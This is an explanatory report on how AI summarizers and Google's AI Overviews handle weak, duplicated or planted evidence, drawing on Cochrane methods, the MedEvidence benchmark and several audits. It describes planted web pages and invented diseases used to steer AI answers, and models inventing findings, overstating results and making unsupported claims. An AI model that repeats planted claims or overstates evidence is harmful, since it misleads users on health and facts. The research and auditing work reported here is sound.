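The more familiar kind of false consensus arises without anyone planting a claim. Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment* describes how a single 2018 review of the marketing agency spread to several business directories. AI answers then mentioned "high account manager turnover" 67 times in the agency's tests. Seer believes the models treated the copies as confirmation, which is plausible, but it didn't test this by removing the copies. Seer rebuts the claim by citing its 79.2% staff retention rate, but that figure covers the whole team and doesn't rule out high turnover among account managers.

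Perplexity cited the 79.2% figure on the day Seer published it, and the claim about turnover soon stopped appearing. By February, after changing its sourcing, Perplexity no longer cited the figure. For a while, one new page from Seer outweighed several copies of the turnover claim, so these systems don't simply count pages.

### Estimating independence

To count sources properly, a summarizer has to work out where each page got its claim, using several kinds of imperfect evidence.

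**Duplicate text** is the easiest to detect. A common method, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder described in 1997, splits each text into overlapping runs of words, then divides the number of runs the two texts share by the total number of distinct runs across the two. For example, the sentences "The council says the Tarn Bridge will reopen on 2 June" and "The Tarn Bridge will reopen on 2 June, the council says" each have nine three-word runs. They share seven of the 11 distinct runs, so their similarity is 7/11, or 0.64, and a system would probably group them.

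But "Drivers can use the Tarn crossing again from 2 June, according to officials" shares no run of three words with either sentence, although its author may have taken the date from one of them. Language models make this kind of rewriting almost effortless. If automated websites spread the invented "Perspective" update this way, a text comparison could easily miss the connection. It can also suggest copying where there was none, because two reporters who attend the same press conference may print the same long quotation.

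**Shared mistakes** can reveal copying even after someone has rewritten the text. Suppose the bridge opened in 1879, but one writer in a hundred would say 1897. Two independent writers would both make this mistake about once in 10,000 times. If one always copies the other, both would make it once in 100 times, which is 100 times as often. A shared correct date is almost no evidence of copying, because good sources should agree. The database researchers Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava built a method on this idea in 2009. It works best when pages contain many facts to compare and some reliable sources exist to reveal the mistakes, but a data void usually has neither.

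Websites whose texts have nothing in common can still have the same owner. A system can check for this by comparing company names, registration records, and the advertising or analytics account numbers in the pages' code, but owners can hide all of these. Owners can also publish on platforms that belong to someone else, as Makosiewicz did with Reddit and Medium and the Pravda network did with VK. A system therefore needs to identify who publishes through an account as well as who owns the website.

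**Citation chains** are more informative when they exist. If eight articles attribute the date to the local newspaper, the system can follow the links back and count one origin. This automates ODNI's rule about citing the most original source. The system has to open that source, because an attribution can be false, as Meta AI's reference to *Le Point* was. Many pages also don't cite their sources, so the system can't trace their information any further.

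Publication dates help show whether pages are independent. A page can't have copied a claim from one that appeared later, and a cluster of articles within hours of the first suggests a common origin. Dates are weak evidence on their own, because a real event also produces many articles at once and website owners can change the dates.

The cases from 2025 and 2026 show how each signal can fail, but they don't provide an error rate for a system that combines the signals. Exact reprints should be fairly easy to group. Rewritten copies are harder to group, and posts by a determined person with several accounts are harder still.

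When the evidence is unclear, a cautious system could treat pages as one source unless they show some sign of separate knowledge, such as an interview, an original document or a reporter at the scene. The Online News Association recommends that reporters ask a source "How do you know that?", and a system could look for the answer in each page. This would reject most reprints, rewritten or not, but also some independent articles that don't explain their reporting. It also wouldn't stop a good forger, since the Reddit post about Xarumei claimed inside knowledge and the Medium article claimed to be an investigation.

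The estimate should also affect the wording of the summary. Reuters forbids its journalists to cite "sources" in the plural when they have only one. With the nine reprints, a summarizer following this rule would attribute the 2 June reopening date to one local newspaper and add that the other websites had reprinted its article, instead of writing that "multiple outlets report" the date.

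## What should a literature summarizer do when studies are few or weak?

Medical researchers have detailed rules for summarizing thin evidence, and designers of AI literature tools could borrow many of them. The rules come from systematic reviews, in which a team decides in advance which studies could answer a question, searches for all of them and judges what they show together. Cochrane, an international non-profit, has published thousands of these reviews on health care. Its reviewers often find only a few poor studies, and sometimes none.

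### Reviews that find no studies

Cochrane often publishes reviews that found no eligible studies. *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) counted 376 of these among the 4,320 reviews in Cochrane's database in August 2010, or 8.7%. *Empty review evaluation* (Jones, 2022) found that they made up 7.6% of new and updated reviews over the next 11 years. One empty review looked for trials of advice that doctors give all the time, to drink more fluids during a respiratory infection.

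"Empty" is slightly misleading, because most of these searches did find studies. The 376 reviews listed an average of 9.6 excluded studies each, and one listed 124. An AI summarizer given the same papers but no eligibility rule would probably summarize them. Cochrane reviewers set their criteria before they search, so they can't easily lower the standard when the results disappoint them.

Yaffe and colleagues give three likely reasons for an empty review: the field is new, the question is very narrow, or the reviewers require a study design that nobody has used. In the last case, strict criteria may exclude weaker studies that could have helped a doctor.

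Researchers disagree about whether a review that finds no eligible studies should discuss ineligible ones. Yaffe and colleagues describe an exchange that began in 2007, when one group proposed that these "empty reviews" should note observations from ineligible papers. Another group replied that conclusions drawn from such papers could mislead readers. Cochrane EPOC's *Reporting empty reviews and results from excluded studies* (2017) offers a compromise. Reviewers who expect to find little can add a second aim in advance, such as describing what people have tried, then set separate criteria for the studies that serve it and report them under a separate heading. Reviewers who merely came across some ineligible studies can mention them cautiously and explain that they didn't search for them systematically.

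When studies are few or weak, a literature summarizer could decline to draw a conclusion but still tell the reader what exists. For example, it might write that no randomised trial has tested a treatment, and then, in a separate paragraph, that four case reports describe its use.

The main objection to publishing empty reviews is that they take a lot of time and money to produce. This matters much less for an AI system, which can report a failed search almost for free. But Cochrane teams document where they looked and what they rejected. If an AI system doesn't provide similar details, "no studies found" may just mean that it searched badly.

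### Grading the certainty of evidence

When a review does find studies, Cochrane's authors use a system called GRADE to rate how far readers can trust the result. More than 100 organisations have adopted GRADE, including the World Health Organization. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

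1. The reviewers choose up to seven outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or side effects, and rate the evidence for each one separately.
2. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty. Evidence from other studies usually starts at "low", because the patients who received a treatment may have differed from those who didn't.
3. The reviewers lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one.
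4. They can raise it, mostly for non-randomised studies, if the effect is very large or grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.
5. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low.

GRADE lists five reasons to lower a rating. The table's last column adds what an AI summarizer would need in order to notice each problem.

| Reason | Meaning | What a summarizer would need |
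|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The studies have flaws, such as many patients dropping out. | The methods section of each paper |
| Inconsistency | The results differ widely and nobody can explain why. | The results of every study |
| Indirectness | The studies cover different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question. | The exact population and outcome in each study |
| Imprecision | There are too few participants or events, so the range of plausible effects is wide. | The numbers of participants and events |
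| Publication bias | Researchers probably left unfavourable results unpublished. | Information about missing studies, for example from trial registers |

A summarizer that reads only abstracts will often lack the first of these, and published papers alone cannot rule out the last.

Schünemann and colleagues illustrate the ratings with two reviews, one of compression stockings on long flights and one of probiotics for children taking antibiotics.

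| Outcome | Evidence | Certainty | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots without symptoms, with stockings | 9 studies, 2,637 people | High | Stockings reduce the risk. |
| Diarrhoea in children under 5, with probiotics | 7 studies, 1,474 children | Moderate, because of risk of bias | Probiotics probably reduce it. |
| Diarrhoea in children over 5, with probiotics | 4 studies, 624 children | Low, because of risk of bias and imprecision | Probiotics may reduce it. |

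At the lowest level, reviewers usually write that the evidence is very uncertain.

Certainty ratings apply to individual outcomes, so a summarizer shouldn't attach one confidence label to an entire summary. For example, the evidence on stockings was high-certainty for clots without symptoms but low-certainty for swelling. The studies used an unvalidated measure of swelling and did not blind the measurement, so knowing who had worn stockings could have influenced the results.

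Choosing the outcomes first also helps decide which questions a summary must answer. The stockings review has a row for deaths even though none of the 2,821 participants died, and a row for side effects even though only four of the nine studies provided usable information. If a summarizer started from a similar list, it could not quietly drop an important outcome just because the papers contained little about it.

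GRADE gives no minimum number of studies. Schünemann and colleagues tell reviewers not to cite the number of studies as a reason for imprecision, because precision depends on how many people took part and how many events occurred. A Cochrane review of cholera vaccines, for example, gave a high rating to a result from a single trial with 204,700 participants. Cochrane also advises that consistent results from flawed studies deserve a weaker conclusion than consistent results from rigorous ones. Flawed studies may agree because they share the same bias.

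### No evidence of an effect and evidence of no effect

Suppose two trials test whether a drug prevents heart attacks.

| | Heart attacks with the drug | Heart attacks without it | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 8 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.34 to 1.86 |
| Large trial | 1,980 of 10,000 | 2,000 of 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.05 |

The risk ratio is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, so 1 means no difference. The confidence interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. Both intervals include 1, so by the usual convention neither trial found a statistically significant difference.

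The trials still support very different conclusions. The large one makes a reduction of more than 6% unlikely, which is good evidence that the drug has little or no effect. The small one is compatible with anything from a 66% reduction to an 86% increase, so it neither clearly shows an effect nor rules one out.

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling both kinds of trial "negative". In *Dealing with insufficient research evidence*, Oxman, Lavis and colleagues (2009) suggest comparing the confidence interval with the smallest effect that would matter in practice. If that effect is a 15% reduction, the large trial rules out an effect that large, but the small trial does not. Researchers can formalise this with an equivalence test, which tests whether the true effect lies within a chosen range of effects too small to matter. Halsey (2025)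 recommends this test, among other methods, in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*.

*A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) found that scientists often misinterpreted non-significant trial results. Reviews can also be misread. In 2023, Cochrane's editor-in-chief corrected commentators who had taken one of its reviews as proof that masks don't work, when its results on promoting mask-wearing were inconclusive.

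Weak studies are hard to summarize accurately because the mistake may already be in the source. If an abstract reports "no effect" after a trial with 100 patients, a summary that repeats the phrase will pass any check that compares its claims with the source. To catch the error, the summarizer has to read the confidence interval as well as the authors' conclusion.

### When to leave results uncombined

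Reviewers often pool studies in a meta-analysis, which calculates a weighted average of their results. Two studies are enough for the calculation, but the average may not mean much. Cochrane's handbook warns against pooling studies that differ too much for an average to be meaningful, and warns that pooling biased studies does not correct their bias.

The cholera review pooled two good trials with inconsistent results. Both compared the same vaccine with a placebo over two years. One gave a risk ratio of 0.24 (interval 0.19 to 0.30) and the other gave 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74), and the intervals don't overlap. The pooled ratio was 0.36, a 64% reduction, but its interval of 0.16 to 0.81 was wider than that of either trial. The reviewers still rated the results as moderate certainty. A summary that gave only the 64% would omit that the vaccine worked much better in one place than in the other.

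Some reviews include too few studies for certain statistical tests. As a rule of thumb, the handbook advises against testing for publication bias with fewer than ten studies, because the test would have too little power to tell a real pattern from chance. It gives similar advice about meta-regression, which looks for reasons that results vary between studies. With four trials, a summarizer can report that the results differ, but it should be very cautious about explaining why.

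The handbook also advises against counting how many studies found a significant effect. In an example from Altman and Bland, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, so a count would have suggested that the drugs didn't work. When researchers combined the trials, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Most of the trials had been too small to detect this.

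Literature tools can easily repeat this mistake. Consensus, an AI search engine for research papers, introduced a meter that shows the share of papers answering yes, no or possibly to a question. Readers can quickly see whether researchers disagree, but the share of papers doesn't measure certainty. A fair summary also needs to include the size and quality of the studies.

### Can language models match the reviewers?

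Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a benchmark called MedEvidence to find out whether models reach the same conclusions as Cochrane's authors from the same studies. It has 284 questions from 100 reviews, based on 329 articles. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model can choose from five answers:

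- higher
- lower
- no difference
- uncertain effect, which means that the reviewers analysed data but couldn't reach a conclusion
- insufficient data, which means that no study had enough data on that outcome and comparison

Polzak and colleagues gave the models the relevant studies, so the models didn't have to search for them. They supplied the full text where its licence allowed and the abstract otherwise, and checked that the studies contained enough numbers to reproduce the reviewers' conclusion. For the "insufficient data" questions, they included studies that covered the right treatments but not the outcome, or the right outcome but a different comparison. These questions resemble the four articles about the Tarn Bridge that never give a reopening date.

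DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, with 62.4% of its answers correct. GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", which they seldom chose and often confused with "no difference". Step-by-step reasoning didn't consistently help, and extra medical training usually made the results worse.

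Conflict between studies can't be the whole explanation, because no model reached 60% even on questions with a single source. One such question was whether daily testing of pupils and staff, instead of ten days of isolation, changed the rate of coronavirus infection in schools. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many test results for staff were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models got it wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing precise evidence about infections with symptoms when the question was about all infections. GRADE's term for this mismatch is indirectness.

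Models also did better when the reviewers rated the evidence more highly. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source agreed with the reviewers' answer, but only 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models take findings at face value and lack the scepticism of human experts.

That reading is plausible, but the fall from 92% to 41% is ambiguous evidence for it. Polzak and colleagues decided whether a source agreed with the reviewers by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that source alone. If the model answered wrongly, the source counted as disagreeing, even if the model had misread the paper. So the 41% partly shows that DeepSeek V3 does badly on questions it has already answered wrongly from each source separately.

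Some of the official answers are also debatable. The annotators chose "no difference" whenever the reviewers had written "no difference" or "no significant difference", but the second phrase can describe an inconclusive result. One question concerned surgical drains and lymphocysts (pockets of fluid that can form after an operation). DeepSeek V3 found that the two studies conflicted and answered "uncertain effect". The benchmark marked this wrong because the reviewers' meta-analysis had found no significant difference. Unless the pooled interval was narrow, the model's answer may have been better.

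### Prompting for a grade

Polzak and colleagues also prompted the models to behave more like reviewers. The models first summarized each article, noting its design and patients and assigning it a level of evidence, and then answered the question from these summaries. They still did worse when the evidence was weaker. The five lowest-scoring models improved with this prompt, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20 percentage points.

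This doesn't rule out using GRADE in prompts, because the prompt used a different scale, which ranked evidence mainly by type of study, from systematic reviews at the top to expert opinion at the bottom. On that scale, a randomised trial would rank fairly high even if many of its test results were missing, although missing data was one reason the reviewers were uncertain about the schools question. The two-step process may also have removed details that the model needed for its final answer. A better test would ask the model about each of GRADE's five problems separately and let it consult the original papers throughout.

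Better access to the papers should help the stronger models. DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percentage points when it was given full texts, where available, instead of only abstracts. Polzak and colleagues point out that many existing literature tools use only abstracts because of licensing restrictions. Such a tool can still report what a study found, but abstracts usually don't include enough detail about the methods to justify a rating of high certainty.

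MedEvidence leaves out two situations that are important for refusal. Polzak and colleagues excluded reviews that found no valid study, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would decline to draw a conclusion when it has no valid studies to draw on. They also discarded conclusions in which the reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it, which is common when evidence is weak. In addition, all 24 models date from 2025 or earlier. The scores therefore don't measure how often a current model would be wrong, but they are a reason to test one before trusting its conclusions.

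### Summaries that claim too much

Experts worried about overconfident reviews well before MedEvidence. In *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models* (Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2023), 16 specialists in systematic reviews read summaries by ChatGPT and two scientific models. All of them found at least some of the summaries almost indistinguishable from real reviews at first glance. On closer reading, their complaints included strong conclusions without evidence, invented references and no assessment of bias in the studies.

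The models in that study wrote entirely from what they had learned in training, so retrieving documents should reduce some of these problems, especially the invented references. But retrieval doesn't assess bias or stop a model from overstating a real result.

Summarizers often overstate findings through small changes in wording. Changing "The drug reduced pain in 60 patients over six weeks" to "The drug reduces pain" turns the result of one trial into a claim about patients in general. Omitting the number of patients and the length of the trial matters most when the evidence is thin, because readers need those details to see why they should be careful.

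*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They found that most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts did. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in summaries by three models as in summaries by experts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although the Claude models stayed close to the originals.

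The papers here do support a summary, so the system should not refuse. It needs to state the study's limits in the same sentence as the result. A 2026 study that Illingworth cites tested six models on 100 articles for a related fault, which is presenting a correlation as a cause. It found that extra instructions in the prompt can reduce this fault.

In April 2026, Claude told Illingworth that a paper he had co-written proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. This was worse than a stretched claim, because the paper describes poetry workshops about environmental change and has nothing to do with memory. He noticed the error only because the paper was his. Illingworth doesn't say whether Claude had the text, but if it didn't, it should have declined to summarize the paper.

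### An invented disease

Using GRADE means assuming that the studies really took place. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed what can happen when they didn't. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed) about "bixonimania", an eye condition that the team had invented and claimed was caused by screens.

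The preprints contained plenty of warnings. One paper states that it is entirely made up. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser" and that the university and its city don't exist.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of the chatbots' answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested ordinary causes such as allergies,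 then bixonimania after ruling those out.

She designed the test to show how false material enters training data. But the chatbots repeated the claim within months of publication, so some may have found the pages through a web search instead, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

A paper in a peer-reviewed journal later cited bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the models treat it as more credible. The citation added no evidence, since the paper had relied on the fake preprint, but a system that gives more weight to peer-reviewed journals could easily have counted it as confirmation.

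A certainty rating would not have solved this problem, because even "very low certainty" implies that somebody studied real patients. A chatbot that wrote "very uncertain evidence suggests that screens cause bixonimania" would still have misled its users. Before grading a study, a summarizer needs to check for signs that it is genuine, such as an institution that exists, a trial registration or other work by the same authors. It also needs to read the whole paper, since a single sentence in this one revealed the hoax. If the only studies of a disease fail these checks, the system should report that it found no reliable evidence that the disease exists.

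### A graded statement or a refusal?

When studies exist but are weak, a graded statement is usually more useful than a refusal to a clinician, who has to decide either way. Oxman and colleagues give the example of aspirin for children with influenza or chickenpox. Only very low-quality evidence suggests that it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but deadly condition. The US Surgeon General still advised against it, because paracetamol is cheap and works just as well. A summarizer that refused to discuss very low-quality evidence would have withheld that warning. The harm an error would do matters here as well as its probability, as it does when a designer sets a threshold for abstaining.

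Cochrane groups have worked on how to word such statements. Cochrane Kidney and Transplant's *Reporting results in CKT reviews* (2017) tells authors to state the certainty next to each result and to use the same wording for each level of certainty. *Informative statements to communicate the findings of systematic reviews of interventions* describes a list of standard phrases based on user testing, interviews and a randomised trial, mostly with members of the public. An AI system could follow such a list consistently.

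The strongest reason for caution is that the system has to grade the evidence correctly. MedEvidence suggests that the models were weakest at recognising uncertainty, and a wrong grade could do more harm than no grade, because "moderate certainty" sounds like a review team's judgement. Readers may also overlook a "may" or a "probably", particularly in a short summary.

A summarizer can avoid much of this risk by using an existing grade. Oxman and colleagues advise policymakers to look first for a systematic review, and a literature tool should do the same. If an up-to-date Cochrane review has graded the evidence on the outcome, the tool can report that grade and its date. If no review exists, the tool can describe each study's design, size and confidence interval without grading the evidence itself. For the small heart attack trial, it might write, "One trial with 100 patients was too small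 to show whether the drug helps or harms."

If there are no eligible studies, the tool should decline to draw a conclusion and list what it searched for and what it excluded. It can also mention trials in progress, so the reader knows when to ask again. About a fifth of the empty reviews that Jones examined listed at least one such trial.

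## How do deployed products decide when to show no summary?

Companies that offer public summarizers rarely explain why a summary is missing. When Google withholds an AI Overview, the user normally sees only the usual links. Google has published its general reasons for withholding one, but not the thresholds. Outsiders must infer the rest from measurements and from the few summaries that disappeared after complaints.

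### Google's criteria

Google's 2025 document on AI Overviews sets two main conditions for showing a summary. It should add something to the ordinary results, and Google should have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google's guide for website owners, *AI features and your website*, mentions only the first condition and adds that AI Overviews "often don't trigger". Google's help page for users, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, gives the example of someone who wants to quickly understand information from several sources. It also warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

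Google also lists situations in which it tries not to show summaries. Some of its rules depend on the topic, which it can judge from the query alone, and others depend on the evidence in the pages that the search found.

| Google's reason for showing no summary | What a system has to examine | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous. | The query | Topic |
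| The query concerns a breaking story. | The query and the date | Topic |
| The query falls into a data void. | The search results | Evidence |
| Confidence in the response is low. | Probably the draft and its sources | Evidence, at least in part |
| A summary would add nothing to the links. | The query and the results page | Neither |

The last column is an interpretation, because Google doesn't describe the tests its systems apply. One of its policies combines the two types, because the topic determines how strong the evidence must be. Google sets a higher bar for reliable supporting sources on subjects that affect people's health or money.

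Google's stated rule on news has become vaguer. In May 2024, Google aimed not to show AI Overviews for "hard news topics". By March 2025, it said only that they "may not appear" for breaking stories. The next edition, Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (May 2025), drops both this sentence and a similar one about current events in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The edit doesn't prove that Google changed its practice, but AI Overviews did cover current events in spring 2026, including the Oscars and the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission.

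When confidence in an AI answer is low, Google's AI Mode generally shows web links instead. Google expects this to happen less often as the product improves.

### The same blank space

If somebody searches for the reopening date of the Tarn Bridge, a topic rule might treat the query as breaking news and withhold the summary, even if the council has just published a clear notice. An evidence rule would allow a summary of that notice. If the search found only the four articles about the crack, the evidence rule would block any summary that gave a date.

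Topic rules take little compute because they can run before the search. They make sense where almost any error would be serious, but they also block well-supported answers and miss obscure questions on harmless subjects such as hot-dog eating. Evidence rules can catch obscure questions, but they are only as good as their checks, and planted pages pass most of those checks.

A user can't tell which type of rule applied, because both leave the same blank space. Google sometimes shows a message that an AI Overview is not available for the search, or that it can't generate one "right now". The second message suggests a technical fault, but neither gives a reason. By contrast, a shop owner whose software requires a minimum number of reviews can count them and see why no summary appeared.

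Researchers could distinguish the two types of rule by repeating the same query while changing the evidence. They could invent a subject and search for it before any page about it exists, after publishing one weak page, and again after publishing several detailed ones. If a summary appeared only at the last stage, that would point to an evidence rule. This works only for invented or very obscure subjects, because researchers can't remove the existing pages about a famous one.

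They would also need to repeat each search. In 2026 tests, Common Sense Media's *Google Search* found that Google's AI features answered the same question differently from one search to the next. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, compared conspiratorial and neutral searches on the same subjects for a week in January 2026 and found that the summaries changed with the wording, most of all for lesser-known conspiracy theories.

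Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* that since 1 December website owners can see how many clicks their pages receive from AI Overviews, and that Google plans to add how often their pages appear. These figures cover only the summaries Google showed, so website owners can't use them to learn why it withheld others.

### What 55,393 searches show

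*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) provides the best outside evidence. For 40 days from 13 March 2026, the researchers' program collected the searches trending in the United States and ran each one in a fresh browser. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 returned an AI Overview.

| Type of search | Number | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| All searches | 55,393 | 13.7% |
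| Questions | 4,198 | 64.7% |
| Other searches | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 1,185 | 46.1% |
| Health | 278 | 26.6% |
| Sports | 28,446 | 9.8% |
| Law and government | 2,924 | 9.6% |
| Politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |
| Beauty and fashion | 142 | 3.5% |

The form of the search made the largest difference to whether a summary appeared. Google showed one for 84.3% of questions beginning with "how" and 73.4% of those beginning with "why", but only 47.9% of those beginning with "who". This fits Google's aim of helping with complex questions. These figures don't show whether Google checked the evidence, because a system can recognise a "how" question before it fetches any pages.

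Xu and colleagues consider the low rate for politics consistent with Google's stated caution on sensitive topics. That may be right, but some subjects that aren't obviously sensitive also had low rates. Sports had nearly the same rate as law and government, and beauty and fashion had the lowest of all. Search length also matters, since two-word searches returned a summary only 3.4% of the time and political searches may often consist of a politician's name. A fairer test would compare political and other searches of the same form and length.

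The study also can't show how Google handles data voids, because trending searches are popular by definition. NPR's questions about foreign propaganda came closer to data voids, and Google showed summaries for nearly all of them.

The rates may already be out of date. In May 2026, Google announced a search box that makes AI answers more prominent. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that by August Google was automatically expanding AI Overviews for some searches, which pushes ordinary results further down the page.

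### Claims without support

Xu and colleagues then used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

- The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, some of them only in general terms.
- They did not mention 7.0%. For example, one summary named a ticket seller for the Coachella music festival that none of its sources mentioned.
- They contradicted 2.7%. One summary described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but its source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.
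- They conflicted with each other on 1.4%.

The last three groups make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Two people checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too favorable to Google.

Even so, the 11.0% rate is probably too high. The program didn't read social media pages, although many summaries cited them. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. A summary could also give the correct temperature, but the cited weather page might have changed by the time the program saved it. Removing weather claims would lower the rate somewhat further.

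The errors were unevenly spread. About 42% of the summaries had support for every claim, while 205 of the 7,491 that the researchers could check had support for fewer than half of their claims. In 64 summaries, no claim had support. A claim-by-claim check before publication should have stopped those 64, unless the program misjudged them.

The websites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 or 0.65 for the ordinary results on the same page. But the credibility of the sources had almost no correlation (about 0.05) with how well they supported the summaries' claims. A summarizer can cite Reuters and still add a claim that Reuters never reported, so a system needs to check the quality of its sources and the support for its claims separately.

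It is harder to judge whether Google withholds the right summaries. Xu and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a topic had summaries and how well sources supported those summaries, and concluded that topics with few summaries aren't necessarily safer. With only 19 topics, the test could easily miss a relation. A good filter might also produce this result by removing the weak drafts from every topic, which would leave summaries that were about equally reliable. The study can measure coverage and the quality of published summaries, but researchers would need to see the drafts Google rejected to know how many good ones it withheld.

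### The Oumi audit

The AI company Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times*, testing whether the answers were true and whether their sources supported them. It used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI created to test language models, and HallOumi, an AI model that checks answers. About 9% of the AI Overviews were inaccurate. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* quotes the newspaper's finding that more than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that did not completely support them. This happened more often after Google upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

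Oumi's measure fails a whole answer for a single unsupported detail, which makes the figure look much worse than the 11.0% from Xu and colleagues. By the same standard, about 58% of the summaries in their study would fail, so the two results are fairly close despite the different questions.

Google told The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that the audit had "serious holes". It made three objections.

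Its first objection was that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. It does, but OpenAI estimated at release that only about 3% of the questions had errors. Those errors might explain up to a third of the inaccurate answers, but probably not most of them.

Google also objected that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another. This is a greater problem for the finding about sources, because judging whether a page fully supports an answer is harder than comparing a name or date with an answer key. Human checks of a sample, like those by Xu and colleagues, would help show whether the AI's grades are reliable.

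Google's third objection was that people don't search for such questions. That is a strong argument against applying the 9% rate to every Google search, as some news coverage did, but a weaker defence of the display rule. Google chose to answer these obscure factual questions, which are where a summarizer most needs to detect that it lacks an answer.

Some of the errors had nothing to do with thin sources. Search Engine Land reported that when asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website but said there was no record of his induction. In another case, it gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. Withholding the first summary would have avoided a false statement, but processing the website's content correctly would have been better.

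### Data voids after the hot-dog hoax

Google has said since 2024 that it tries to avoid showing AI Overviews in data voids. Germain's invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists still appeared in them in February 2026, and Google replied that it was working on the problem. In the May 2026 On Point radio programme *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Germain recalled that the false answer stayed up for weeks.

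Google eventually corrected the summary rather than removing it. When Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* repeated the search, an AI Overview still appeared, but it stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. By the time of the radio programme, Google's AI described the idea as a deliberate hoax and cited Germain.

This answer is better than showing nothing, but Google could give it only because the BBC's article had supplied the missing information. Germain's other hoax suggests that Google had not fixed the general problem. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched for the best hula-hooping traffic police and received an AI Overview full of officers Germain had invented.

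In May, Google changed its spam policy, which lists practices that can make a website lose its place in search results. The policy already covered attempts to manipulate page rankings, and it now also names attempts to manipulate AI responses. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reports that Google said the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. On the day of the update, Germain found another website using the same trick.

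A spam policy can deter companies that depend on Google for customers, but it targets dishonest publishers and doesn't address thin evidence. The fan website behind the false *Encanto 2* summary had not tried to deceive anyone, so it didn't violate such a policy. Under an evidence rule, the summarizer would withhold the claim or attribute it to a single website because nothing else supported it, whatever the publisher's motive.

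Google has also acknowledged that its filters miss some meaningless questions. A spokesperson told *Wired* that "nonsensical prompts" were still likely to produce strange AI Overviews, according to Straight Arrow's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*.

### The liver-test summaries

In January 2026, *The Guardian* investigated AI Overviews on health. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported that experts had called one overview "dangerous". The overview gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity, which could mislead people with serious liver disease.

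Google removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that neither search showed an AI Overview two days after the first report. But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* noted that slightly different wordings could still produce one. Google declined to comment on individual removals but confirmed that it acts when summaries lack context.

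Google most likely blocked particular phrases, though outsiders can only partly work out what happened. A topic rule would also have blocked summaries for the reworded searches, because the topic was the same. An evidence rule would probably have blocked them too, since the same medical pages were available. Blocking phrases is quick and useful in an emergency, but it protects only people who use those words.

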